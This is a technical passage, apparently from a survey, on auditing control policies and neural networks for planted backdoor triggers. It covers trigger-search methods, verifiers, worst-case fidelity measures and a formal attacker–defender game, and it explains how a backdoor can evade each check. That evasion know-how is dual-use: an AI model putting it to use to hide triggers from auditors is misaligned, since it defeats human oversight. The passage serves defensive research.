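Damage searches can also have too little feedback to guide them. If each run is recorded only as "failed" or "did not fail", and almost none fail, the results don't show which inputs came closer to causing a failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found a way around this for ordinary faults in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. Their main example was a simulated humanoid that had to remain standing and fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, random testing needs about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of at least one fall, more than the 300,000 used to train the agent.

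The researchers got the extra information from earlier versions of the agent, saved during training, which had fallen much more often. They trained a predictor on those falls to estimate the probability of failure from the starting posture and the stage of training. They then generated many starting postures, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell.

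The median search took 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. For a simulated racing car, it took five episodes instead of 1,000, or 198 times fewer in the median case. The computing time needed to find a humanoid fall dropped from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

This approach assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. That is reasonable for ordinary faults, since a posture that is awkward for the final agent was probably awkward for earlier versions too. The assumption may not hold for a planted trigger. A version saved before the attacker planted the backdoor contains no sign of it, and an auditor would usually have to get earlier versions from the vendor that supplied the final agent. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look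 nothing like the earlier ones.

This kind of predictor might still help a little in the pump example. Early versions of the controller would probably have failed most often with a nearly full tank, at any temperature, so the predictor would favor full tanks but not cold ones in particular. The candidates also come from the distribution of starting conditions used in training, so they would never include an injected trigger.

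The same predictor can speed up estimates of how often an agent fails. For the humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough for an estimate within a factor of three at 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 under random testing. The calculation corrects for deliberately choosing risky starts. But Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate will often be too low if the predictor underrates some failures. It could easily underrate a backdoor that no earlier version of the agent had.

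### Trigger search in control policies

PolicyCleanse, BIRD and Plan2Cleanse all search for planted triggers in control policies. None uses a surrogate, and all three evaluate a suspected trigger by its effect on the policy's behavior or reward.

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied contests between two simulated robots, where the trigger is a sequence of movements by the opponent. Its method trains a new opponent by reinforcement learning and rewards it when the tested agent does badly. The opponent moves for 10 steps, or 40 in a contest between four-legged robots, then stands still for 50 steps while the program adds up the agent's reward. The wait is necessary because an agent takes several steps to collapse after seeing the trigger.

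The test used 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game. A single search, from one random setup of the game, found a trigger as little as 11.6% of the time with the four-legged robots and 36.6% with humanoids. The method flags an agent if any of its searches succeeds, and with many setups it classified every agent correctly. At an 11.6% success rate, it takes 25 independent searches to reach a 95% chance of at least one success. Since none of the 50 clean agents in each game was flagged, the rule of three gives a false alarm rate below 6% for similar agents in one game, with 95% confidence.

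*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) starts from the network's value function, which estimates future reward. An attacker who plants a backdoor by rewarding the harmful action also inflates this estimate wherever the trigger appears. These corrupted values make VIPER's weights unreliable, but BIRD uses them as evidence of a backdoor. It searches for a change to the readings that raises the estimated value as far as possible, with penalties that favor small, compact changes. It then applies the change at every step and measures the actual reward. If the reward falls by at least 90% of the largest possible difference, BIRD reports a backdoor.

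There were nine test scenarios, each with five backdoored and five clean policies. Chen and colleagues report an F1 score for each,

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of backdoored policies flagged, FP the number of clean ones flagged, and FN the number of backdoored ones missed. The score was 1.000 in a team combat game, 0.909 in the video game Qbert and 0.667 in a contest between two humanoids.

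Because there were only ten policies, false alarms can be inferred from these scores. A score of 0.909 means that BIRD flagged all five backdoored policies and one clean one. A score of 0.667 means that it flagged one, three or all five of the clean policies. In Space Invaders, the scores imply that it flagged none of the five clean policies in one test and two of the same five in another, so its verdict on a clean policy can apparently change from run to run. Chen and colleagues chose the 90% threshold to rule out false positives, but some remained. They also recognize that an attacker could supply a harmless value function with a backdoored policy.

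*Plan2Cleanse* repeats four steps in the main version of its planning search.

1. Pick a promising sequence from those tried so far.
2. Add one more action, either at random or from the neighborhood of the best action tried at that point, meaning the actions closer to it than to any other.
3. Simulate what follows and total the reward that the policy loses.
4. Pass this total back along the sequence, so that later rounds extend the most damaging ones.

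The comparison with PolicyCleanse and random actions covered the robot contests and a simulated radio network. In the radio network, the researchers varied how reliably the trigger worked.

| Setting | Random actions | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robots | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid robots | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Radio network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
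| Radio network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Radio network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

*Share of searches that found a trigger within 1,000 episodes, as reported in Plan2Cleanse.*

The planning search also found triggers faster, taking an average of 46 simulated steps in the humanoid contest, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse.

The column for random actions gives a rough idea of how rare these triggers were. If random actions find a trigger in a share T of searches, and the 1,000 episodes in each search are independent, the chance of hitting it in one episode is about −ln(1 − T)/1,000. That chance is one in 1,100 for the four-legged robots and one in 76,000 for the rarest case in the radio network. The pump's box, with a uniform mass of one in 2,500, falls within this range. A box in six sensors is far rarer, at one in 16 billion, and the experiments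 provide no evidence that planning would find one.

These tests also seem to have used triggers that do some damage even when matched only approximately, which makes them much easier to find by search. In the humanoid contest, the sequences that Plan2Cleanse found were an average distance of 2.5 from the planted sequence, compared with 3.7 for ordinary movements. The found sequences were therefore only moderately similar to the real trigger, but they still made the agent fall.

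For the pump, a planning search would control the inflow and the water temperature. If its objective rises with the tank level, the search will move toward a nearly full tank. Nothing steers it toward temperatures between 0.10 and 0.12, so a 95% chance of hitting that band takes about 150 runs at random temperatures. Random starts would take 1,500, and the reduction comes entirely from steering the tank level, which the damage depends on. Each additional sensor that the trigger restricts to 2% of its range would multiply the number of runs by 50 if it had no effect on the objective.

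*Plan2Cleanse* says that its search cannot cover every sequence and may miss rare triggers, and recommends repeating it with different random seeds. If each search independently succeeds 73.5% of the time, three searches have a 98% chance of at least one success. Repetition helps much less when a trigger has no border, because each search is then hardly better than random sampling in the directions where the cost function gives no guidance. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves a stricter limit. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can backdoor a classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original.

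### False alarms from clean networks

Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean policies, and none in a further 100,000 episodes with random noise added to the rewards. In the video game tests, however, one clean network came close to being flagged. For these games, the method covers one patch of the screen at a time and counts the frames in which covering exactly one patch changes the action. In backdoored networks, that patch matched the trigger's location in 70% to 94% of those frames. In a clean network shown the same kind of trigger, it matched in 9 of 18, and the paper counts the network as clean because that is not more than half.

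A stronger search would probably raise more false alarms, because clean networks also behave badly in some states. Some of these states are adversarial examples, in which a small, calculated change makes an ordinary network give a different output. They become easier to find as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a network's preference for "run" depends on each input with a weight of 0.1. Shifting two inputs by 0.02 each in the worst direction changes the preference by 0.004, while shifting 160 inputs changes it by 0.32, which may be enough to reverse the action. A tree that tests only a few inputs, none of them close to a threshold, keeps the same action, so a disagreement search reports the state.

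The size of a change does not distinguish a trigger from an adversarial example, which Chen and colleagues point out can be just as small. When they replaced BIRD's reward test with a size test, F1 scores in three scenarios fell from 0.667–1.000 to 0.263–0.571. Measuring damage is more selective because many adversarial examples reverse a single action, which the controller corrects at the next reading. But an adversarial change that persists over many readings can harm a plant even if its network has no backdoor.

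Other false alarms come from physically impossible states. Suppose the pump's network also received the tank level from one second earlier. A search over all possible inputs could then return a state in which the tank is 90% full now and was 10% full a second ago. The network's action there may be arbitrary, as with readings outside the sensors' normal range. Uddin and colleagues' radio controllers also receive past measurements, so most combinations of their inputs are probably impossible in the same way.

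Uesato and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing only starting conditions from the training distribution. A planning search that controls only the pump's inflow and temperature also avoids it, because the simulator produces every state the search visits. Both restrictions also rule out injected triggers, which can be physically impossible. An auditor can safely discard impossible states only if an attacker cannot alter the signal between the sensors and the network.

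The most awkward false alarms are real weaknesses that nobody planted. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid had no backdoor, but a well-guided search still made it fall after about 33 episodes. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse both treat a fall as proof of a trigger in their humanoid games. Their clean agents passed, but a search as efficient as Uesato and colleagues' might have flagged some of them. Guo and colleagues ran further experiments to argue that the triggers they found were not natural weaknesses, which a fall alone could not have shown. An operator would still want to repair a natural weakness, but it is not evidence that anyone tampered with the network.

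## Can a worst-case fidelity measure expose the trigger?

A search may find no trigger only because it checked the wrong states. To rule a trigger out, an auditor needs a result that holds for every state. Worst-case measures are meant to provide one by taking the largest difference between network and surrogate instead of the average, so a trigger counts in full however rare it is. But the smallest copying error also counts in full, and with on/off actions the basic measure does not distinguish such an error from a trigger.

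### Maximum deviation

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, measure how far a model f departs from a reference model f₀ that people already regard as safe. The maximum deviation is

max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C

D measures the difference between two outputs. C is the certification set, which should contain every input the model might conceivably receive, including very unlikely ones such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. The probability of an input has no effect on the result.

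For the pump, f is the network, f₀ is the single-test tree and C is the whole square of readings. D is 1 where the actions differ and 0 where they match. The maximum deviation is then 1, and it occurs at every state in the trigger box and nowhere else. The result would be the same even if the trigger mass were one in a trillion.

If the maximum deviation were zero, the network and tree would be the same function on C, so whatever an engineer proved about the tree would hold for the network in every run that stays inside C. Average fidelity gave Farooq and Iqbal only a vacuous bound. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes "faithful" surrogates, which must match the original everywhere in a chosen domain, from surrogates with high empirical fidelity on a finite set of points, and notes options in between.

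Comparing the tree with the rule the engineers intended is much easier, because both are readable, but it is no substitute for checking the network itself. Wei and colleagues point out that, for a suitable D, the network's maximum deviation from a reference is at most the sum of its maximum deviation from the surrogate and the surrogate's maximum deviation from the reference. The pump's tree is identical to the intended rule, so the second term is zero and the bound equals the first, the surrogate's worst-case fidelity. In 2022 they knew of no method for explaining a trained model that guarantees a limit on that first term.

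### Two trees

Maximum deviation is easy to compute when both models are decision trees whose tests each use a single sensor. Each leaf is a box of states with one output, so the difference between the trees' outputs is constant wherever a leaf of one overlaps a leaf of the other. A program can find the maximum by checking each overlapping pair once.

The pump's single-test tree has two leaves, and the five-test tree that includes the backdoor has six. Of the 12 possible pairs of leaves, six overlap, and the actions match in five of those. The sixth is the trigger box, where one tree runs the pump and the other switches it off. Six comparisons are therefore enough to find the trigger with certainty. Two trees with 1,800 leaves each have at most 3.24 million pairs, which is still little work for a computer.

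*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) applies a similar idea to models that combine many trees. The number of leaf combinations grows quickly in these models, so Wei and colleagues stopped their own calculations for them after two hours and reported upper and lower bounds.

A worst-case comparison of two distilled trees can't expose the backdoor if both trees lack it, as two trees distilled from the same nominal log almost certainly would. One of the models compared has to be the network or something exactly equivalent to it.

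Some neural networks have exactly equivalent decision trees. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron's output is zero until its weighted input becomes positive, then rises in a straight line. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that a fully connected ReLU network with one output has a decision tree that gives the same output for every input. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) presents an algorithm that produces an equivalent tree for controllers with discrete actions.

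Such a tree contains any backdoor the network has, but nobody could read it. Its tests combine all the sensors, and the construction in *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (2024) has to account for every pattern of active and inactive neurons. A single layer of 64 neurons has up to 2,081 patterns with the pump's two sensors and up to about 83 million with six, and further layers add more.

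### Checking a network leaf by leaf

A more practical approach is to keep the readable tree and check the network against it one leaf at a time. The tree's action is constant within a leaf, so the auditor only needs to know whether the network takes that action everywhere in the leaf's box. Existing tools called verifiers are built for this kind of question. Wei and colleagues observe that verifiers in effect compare a network with a constant.

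Suppose the pump's network computes a score and runs the pump when the score is positive. For the leaf where the tree runs the pump, the procedure is as follows.

1. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the score over the whole box.
2. If the lower bound is above zero, the network runs the pump everywhere in the box, so discard the box.
3. If the upper bound is below zero, the network keeps the pump off everywhere in the box, so record the box as a disagreement.
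4. Otherwise, split the box in two and repeat the procedure on each half.

Splitting the input region is necessary partly because the bounds are loose. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons. The bounds put the network's output between 0 and 3, but the true maximum is 2. The error comes from one neuron that is active for some inputs and inactive for others. In the quarter of the input square where the first input is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.5, that neuron is always active, and the same calculation gives the exact output range for that quarter, 1 to 2.

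*E-Globe* (2026) splits on neurons instead of inputs, so each half fixes the behavior of one more neuron. It stops when its upper and lower bounds are close enough or when it reaches an iteration limit. If a case is undecided, it returns the gap between the bounds, and an auditor has to treat that box as unchecked.

A verifier can check a whole region at once, which an ordinary query cannot do. If its results were always exact, 34 checks would locate a six-sensor trigger among 15.6 billion boxes, compared with 12 for the pump's trigger. Real verifiers perform far worse because many of their results are "undecided". They also need the network's weights.

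### What verifiers can handle

Most work on comparing two models concerns a network and a smaller version of itself. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same class is coNP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time on the hardest cases. Their tool, VeryDiff, passes a region of inputs through both networks at once and bounds the difference between them at every layer. If the final bound is too loose, VeryDiff splits the region.

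| Networks compared | Property | Proofs by VeryDiff | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | outputs nearly equal | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| Handwritten digits | outputs nearly equal | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| Particle physics | same class when confident | 77 | 18 | 325 |

*Results from Teuber and colleagues. α,β-CROWN is a leading general-purpose verifier. Speedups are for cases that both tools solved, and the one for digits may be exaggerated.*

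These figures count proofs that two networks are equivalent. An auditor looking for a backdoor is just as interested in counterexamples, which prove that the networks are not equivalent. On the digits, the general tool found 110 counterexamples and VeryDiff found 62. Teuber and colleagues suspect that the general tool's built-in attack methods explain the difference.

VeryDiff is fast because the two networks it compares have the same layers and similar weights. A decision tree has no layers or weights of this kind, so the method can't compare a network with its tree surrogate. The leaf-by-leaf procedure has to use single-network verifiers instead. Wei and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tested those on small neighborhoods around individual inputs, with a radius of at most 0.1 in normalized units. The pump's upper leaf is much larger, covering half of the square.

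Verification over whole input spaces has advanced since then. Athavale and colleagues check whether a small change to any possible input could reverse a single network's confident decision. Their method handled networks with 500 neurons, or six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs, whereas the previous best method handled 15 ReLU neurons. Many control policies are no larger than that, so leaf-by-leaf checking looks feasible for at least some of them. But no known study reports how long it takes to check a distilled tree against its network. A tree like Farooq and Iqbal's would need about 1,800 checks, although most of its boxes would be small, which tends to tighten the bounds.

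A vendor could also make the checks easier by choosing a model that adds up the outputs of small networks, each of which reads only a few inputs. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies models of this kind. A verifier can bound each small network separately to get certified limits on its deviation.

### Why on/off actions defeat the basic measure

A clean pump network has its threshold at x = 0.5, but the tree misplaces it at 0.505. At x = 0.502 the network runs the pump and the tree does not, so the maximum deviation is 1. It would also be 1 if the threshold were off by a billionth. Since no distilled tree places every threshold perfectly, the measure returns 1 for practically every surrogate, with or without a backdoor.

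Teuber and colleagues had the same problem with pruned networks. They write that it is typically impossible to prove that a pruned network makes the same choices as the original over large parts of the input space, because pruning always changes some behavior.

Continuous actions cause less trouble because a small error produces only a small deviation. *SimCert* (2026) uses the standard requirement that the outputs of a network and its compressed copy differ by at most ε at every input in the domain. If the variable-speed pump's surrogate sets the speed in steps of 0.1, ordinary rounding gives a maximum deviation of 0.05, and the backdoor raises it to about 1. As with residuals, a misplaced jump from stopped to full speed would hide this difference.

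For on/off actions, Wei and colleagues recommend comparing the scores behind the decision, such as the probability of each action. Suppose the network's probability of "run" rises gradually around x = 0.5, following the curve 1/(1 + e^(−(x − 0.5)/0.01)), and falls to 0.001 in the trigger box. The tree's probability is 0 below its threshold and 1 above it. The deviation then reaches 0.62 at the misplaced threshold and 0.999 in the trigger box.

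This depends on the network's action probabilities changing gradually near its thresholds. If the curve were ten times steeper, the misplaced threshold would produce a deviation of 0.993. An attacker could also train the network to make "off" only slightly more likely than "run" in the trigger box. If the probability of "run" there were 45%, the deviation would be 0.55, which is smaller than the ordinary error's, but a controller that always takes the more likely action would still switch the pump off.

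### Repairs and what they miss

Several other changes are meant to stop ordinary errors from dominating the result. The table shows what happens when they are applied to two networks, one clean and one backdoored. Both cases use the tree with its threshold at 0.505.

| Measure | Clean network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum deviation in action | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum deviation in probability of "run" | 0.62 | 0.999 |
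| The same in action, ignoring states within 0.01 of the tree's threshold | 0 | 1 |
| Area of the largest disagreement region | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Width of the thickest disagreement region | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Maximum deviation weighted by consequence | 2 | 80 |
| Fidelity of the worst leaf, uniform sampling | 99.0% | 99.0% |

With **tolerance bands**, the auditor removes from the certification set all states within a chosen distance of the tree's thresholds. A band of 0.01 on each side removes 2% of the pump's square and none of the trigger box. It also greatly reduces the verifier's work, because boxes that straddle the network's threshold stay undecided however often the verifier splits them. At a box width of 1/1,024, about a thousand such boxes lie along the pump's threshold, and with six sensors there could be 10¹⁵.

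The auditor misses any trigger inside a band. This would not matter much in the pump, since a wrong action near x = 0.5 does little damage, but other controllers have thresholds where a wrong action is dangerous. Bands also exclude much of the space in a large tree. A leaf 0.1 wide on each of six sensors keeps only 26% of its volume after the auditor removes 0.01 from every side, and a leaf 0.02 wide on any sensor disappears completely. The auditor should also fix the width beforehand, because widening the band until the disagreements are gone could remove the trigger too.

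The band can be based on the network's confidence instead of its distance from a threshold. Teuber and colleagues require two networks to agree only on inputs where the original network's confidence reaches a chosen level, such as 90%. This gives useful guarantees over larger regions, but it assumes that the original network can be trusted, and in an audit that network is the one suspected of containing a backdoor. A 90% level would exempt a backdoor that switches the pump off with 55% confidence.

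An auditor can also join neighboring disagreements into connected regions and report the size of each region. Thickness is a better measure of size than area. The threshold error is a strip with 12.5 times the area of the trigger box, but the largest square that fits inside the strip has sides of 0.005, compared with 0.02 for the box. Thickness fails when the trigger is also thin, for instance if it covers a range of 0.002 in tank level at all temperatures. A trigger that touches an ordinary error region will also merge with it, and the auditor may then mistake the whole region for a boundary error.

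The auditor can weight each disagreement by the reward at stake. With the figures used earlier for VIPER's weights, the wrong action loses 2 units of reward near the threshold and 80 when the tank is nearly full. This measure separates the two networks more widely than any other in the table. However, it requires values that the attacker could not have influenced and, like a damage search, can miss slow or unmeasured harm. A legitimate response that the tree lacks, such as stopping an overheating pump, may also score 80.

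The lowest fidelity of any leaf is still an average over the states in that leaf, so it is not a true worst-case measure. In the pump example, the leaf with the lowest fidelity is the one that contains the threshold error, so the trigger does not affect the reported figure. In large trees, chance alone is enough to produce a leaf with low fidelity. Farooq and Iqbal's 20,000 test states average about 11 for each of the 1,800 leaves. If every state had the same 2.1% chance of a disagreement, about two leaves would have a fidelity of 73% or lower.

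The range of the network's scores in each leaf is more informative than the leaf's fidelity. Wei and colleagues plot a model's lowest and highest log-odds within each leaf of the reference tree. With the pump's gradual curve and an exact threshold, the lowest log-odds of "run" in the upper leaf would be 0 for the clean network and −6.9 for the backdoored one. The plot also shows the auditor which leaf to split and examine. As with any measure based on scores, a backdoor with barely negative log-odds would look like a boundary error.

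### Tail averages

A tail average is the mean deviation over the worst fraction α of states, such as the worst 0.1%, and is known in finance as expected shortfall. It lies between the mean and the maximum, and it is less sensitive to tiny errors than the maximum because it does not depend on one extreme state.

With on/off actions, a worst-case measure cannot reveal a rare trigger in a realistic surrogate. If the surrogate disagrees with the network on a fraction e of states, the average disagreement over the worst fraction α of states is e/α, up to a limit of 1. Farooq and Iqbal's trees disagreed with the networks on 2.1% of states, so the average over the worst 0.1% is already 1, and missing a trigger can't raise it. With α at 5%, the average would be 0.42, and missing a trigger with a probability of one in a million would add only 0.00002.

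The tail average is more informative when actions are continuous. The variable-speed surrogate with steps of 0.1 has rounding errors of up to 0.05, so without a backdoor the tail average is about 0.05 for any small α.

| Sampling | Tail | Without backdoor | With backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | worst 0.1% | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Nominal | worst one in a million | 0.050 | 1 |
| Uniform | worst 0.1% | 0.050 | 0.43 |

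The nominal result for the worst 0.1% is 2% higher with the backdoor than without it, a larger relative change than in the mean but too small to prompt an investigation. The worst millionth, in the second row, shows the backdoor much more clearly, but estimating it takes millions of states, so the auditor faces the same sampling problem as before. Uniform sampling gives a clear signal from 20,000 states, about eight of which would lie in the trigger box.

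A misplaced jump can hide even that signal. If the jump is at x = 0.501 instead of 0.5, it causes errors close to 1 on 0.1% of the square, and these fill the whole tail.

Wei and colleagues suggest a related direction for research, which is to fit the surrogate so that a high quantile of its error, rather than the average, stays small. With a backdoor, the choice of quantile would be a problem, because a surrogate fitted to the 99.9% quantile can have large errors on 0.1% of states, a thousand times the nominal mass of the pump's trigger.

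### The cost of covering every state

Without a verifier, an auditor can get a worst-case guarantee only from a grid whose spacing matches the trigger's smallest possible width, w. With d sensors, the grid needs (1/w)^d points, or 50^d for a width of 0.02.

| Sensors | Points | Time at a million queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | under a second |
| 6 | 15.6 billion | 4.3 hours |
| 8 | 39 trillion | 1.2 years |
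| 10 | 98 quadrillion | 3,100 years |

Halving the assumed width multiplies the six-sensor figure by 64, and the guarantee says nothing about narrower triggers.

However, the number of queries needed depends on how many sensors the trigger constrains, not on how many the controller has. For example, a trigger in a controller with 160 inputs might confine only two of them, each to 2% of its range, and work for any values of the rest. About 217,000 uniformly random queries have at least a 95% chance of hitting every possible trigger of that kind, across all 12,720 pairs of inputs, because each query tests one combination of values for every pair. An auditor could run these queries in a fraction of a second, so they are a sensible minimum for any audit, provided they produce few enough disagreements to examine.

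An auditor who knows how quickly the network's score can change can check fewer points, because a score far above zero at one point rules out a trigger within some distance of it. Wei and colleagues analyze searches with a fixed number of queries q over d sensors. If both models are smooth within known pieces, the gap between the largest deviation found and the true maximum shrinks in proportion to q^(−1/(d + 2)), so halving it takes 16 times as many queries with two sensors and 256 times as many with six. They find no such improvement when one model is a black box, even if the other is readable, because the black box may change abruptly anywhere.

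### Choosing the certification set

The certification set determines which triggers the measure can detect. Wei and colleagues include every input that is within a distance r of some recorded input on every feature. At r = 0 the set is just the recorded data, and as r grows it expands to the whole input space.

One of their case studies shows how much r matters. It compared a reference decision tree with a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, both predicting whether a person has a high income. The second model's curve for capital losses had an odd dip between 1,598 and 1,759 dollars, which they regard as a possible artifact. In the leaf that had the largest deviation for most values of r, the dip did not appear when r was 0.6 standard deviations or less. When r was 0.8 or more, the states with the largest deviation all lay inside the dip. This is encouraging because the method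 found a narrow anomaly that nobody had specified in advance. But the model was readable and its features made separate contributions, so the dip was much easier to find than a trigger in a neural network.

Whether the set reaches the pump's trigger box depends on r in the same way. If the closest recorded state is a tank 85% full at a temperature of 0.15, r has to be at least 0.05 for the set to reach the box.

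| Certification set | What it misses | Typical false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states only | any trigger that the log never reached | copying errors in ordinary operation |
| States near recorded ones | triggers far from normal operation, including most injected ones | rare but legitimate responses |
| All physically possible states | injected triggers with impossible readings | arbitrary actions in states that never occur |
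| All values the network accepts | no trigger, if the check is complete | arbitrary actions in impossible states |

A worst-case search can return impossible inputs even with ordinary data. When Wei and colleagues maximized deviation over large sets, some solutions described a female husband, although such combinations contributed little to the result. They distinguish impossible inputs from improbable ones and expect the impossible set to be smaller and more constrained. For a pump network that also receives the previous second's tank level, the auditor could require the current and previous levels to differ by at most 0.01. This limit would also exclude from the search any trigger that an attacker injects by sending an impossible pair.

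An auditor can run the check both with and without the impossible states. An operator with well-protected wiring may reasonably give less attention to disagreements that appear only when those states are included.

### What a large deviation means

Wei and colleagues treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, not necessarily a safety risk, since two models can differ for good reasons. They consider the states where it occurs as important as its size. In a mortgage example, the reference tree gave every applicant in one leaf a 65% chance of approval. A newer model gave some of them much lower chances because of low incomes and high debts, and an expert might well prefer the newer model there. In another leaf, where applicants had debts above 52% of income, the newer model favored those who had requested preapproval, and an expert might prefer the tree.

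A small deviation can also be misleading. Wei and colleagues warn that someone could choose the reference model to hide safety problems. If a vendor supplies both a backdoored network and a tree that copies it perfectly, the maximum deviation is zero, and only someone who reads the tree would find the backdoor.

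## Can a surrogate that missed the backdoor still protect the plant?

The pump's single-test tree doesn't help in an audit, because it runs the pump at every state in the trigger box. But a good controller would do the same, so the operator could run the tree beside the network and compare their actions at every reading. The two would agree until the tank is about 91% full of cold water, when the network would switch the pump off and the tree would keep it on. The operator would then have a trigger state, supplied by the attacker, without having searched for one.

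The comparison also works for many injected triggers. A tree assigns every possible reading to some leaf, so if an attacker sends a tank level of 1.2, the tree still runs the pump. The comparison does not help against false readings that cause both models to make the same mistake. If an attacker reports a full tank as 30% full, the tree and the network both switch the pump off, and the operator sees no disagreement.

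The tree can protect the plant only if it has not learned the backdoor itself. A tree fitted to nominal data is unlikely to learn it, because the sample will rarely include a trigger state, and pruning or a minimum leaf size would probably remove any branch for that state. These limits make the tree worse for auditing the network but better for monitoring it. An operator may therefore want a large tree fitted to widely sampled states to look for backdoors, and a small one fitted to ordinary operation to run beside the network.

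### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyze this kind of detection as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The defender only has to judge one input, when the model receives it, and does not have to decide whether the model has a backdoor, which can be infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the basic version, functions have two possible outputs, such as "run" and "off".

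1. The attacker picks an original function f and a distribution D of inputs.
2. A random draw from D fixes the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, picks an altered function f*. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input from D, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting wins in the first case and rejecting wins in the second.

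The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The defender gets a complete description of the function and can run it on more inputs drawn from the distribution D. For the pump, D is the nominal distribution, f is the intended rule, f* is the backdoored network and ε is one in a million. For continuous outputs, Christiano and colleagues suggest a mean squared difference between f and f* of at most ε and a difference of at least 1 at the trigger. The variable-speed pump just meets both conditions.

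### How often the defender can win

With unlimited computing time, the highest chance of winning that a defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class of functions that the attacker can choose from. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Take the rules of the form "run the pump at level c or above". They can give a single state either label, but no such rule runs the pump at the lower of two levels and switches it off at the higher one, so d is 1. For rules that switch the pump off inside one rectangle and run it everywhere else, d is 4.

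The class has to contain both f and f*, so for a neural network it consists of every function a network of that size can compute. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post from the Alignment Research Center, puts a network's VC dimension at roughly its number of parameters. The theorem's proof places the defender's best guarantee between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, and neither limit falls below one half.

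| VC dimension | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.97% | 99.999% |
| 5,000 | 92.5% | 99.75% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 50% |

*Limits on the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning, for ε of one in a million.*

A small ε makes an audit less likely to sample the trigger, but it improves the defender's chances because a rarer trigger has less effect on a copy made from ordinary data. The figures for large networks are worst cases over every distribution and function the attacker might choose. ARC notes that learning often works much better than VC dimension predicts, in which case the defense would also work better.

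The upper limit comes from an attacker who leaves no pattern to learn. The attacker takes d inputs that the function class can label in every possible way, assigns probability ε to each of d − 1 of them, and labels those d − 1 at random. The altered function changes only the trigger's label, so the labels look random under both functions. The defender can only guess on these d − 1 inputs and loses half the time there. Together, they have probability (d − 1)ε under D.

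The lower limit comes from a method ARC calls "distillation plus ensembling". The defender trains a surrogate on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labelled by the function under test, and uses it to predict the output at the suspect input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects if most of the predictions differ from the function's actual output.

For the pump, each surrogate would need about 200,000 nominal readings. Each sample has an 18% chance of including a trigger state, which could spoil that surrogate's prediction. With 25 surrogates, the chance that 13 or more of the samples include a trigger state is below 0.04%. A single sample of 5 million readings would almost certainly include one, so several small samples are safer than one large one. These figures hold only if the readings are independent. Consecutive readings from one visit to the box should go to the same surrogate,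 because shuffling the log first could spread them across every surrogate.

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also show that any class of functions that can be learned in polynomial time can be defended in polynomial time. CART is fast, but nobody has proved such a guarantee for CART trees copied from a neural network. The paper's appendix gives an alternative that needs only one surrogate, drawn at random from functions close to the one under test. Its guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but Christiano and colleagues hope that random changes to the network's weights could approximate this method without retraining.

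### Trees and circuits

If the policy is a decision tree, the defender may not need a surrogate. When the tree's inputs are yes-or-no values and all combinations are equally likely, the defender can count how many different inputs the tree tests before reaching a leaf, and reject the state if there are too many.

This works because a leaf reached after k different tests covers a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. The trigger lies in one leaf of the original tree and one leaf of the altered tree, and the trees disagree wherever those two leaves overlap. This overlap can cover at most a fraction ε of inputs, so at least one of the leaves must be deep. Few random inputs reach the deep leaves of a tree of moderate size, so the original tree's leaf is probably shallow, in which case the altered tree's leaf must be deep.

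The same idea would work on the pump's five-test tree under uniform sampling. Its trigger leaf covers 0.04% of the square and the next smallest leaf covers 0.16%, so a cutoff of 0.1% would flag only the trigger leaf. But the operator is running a network, and the tree distilled from it has that leaf only if distillation captured the backdoor.

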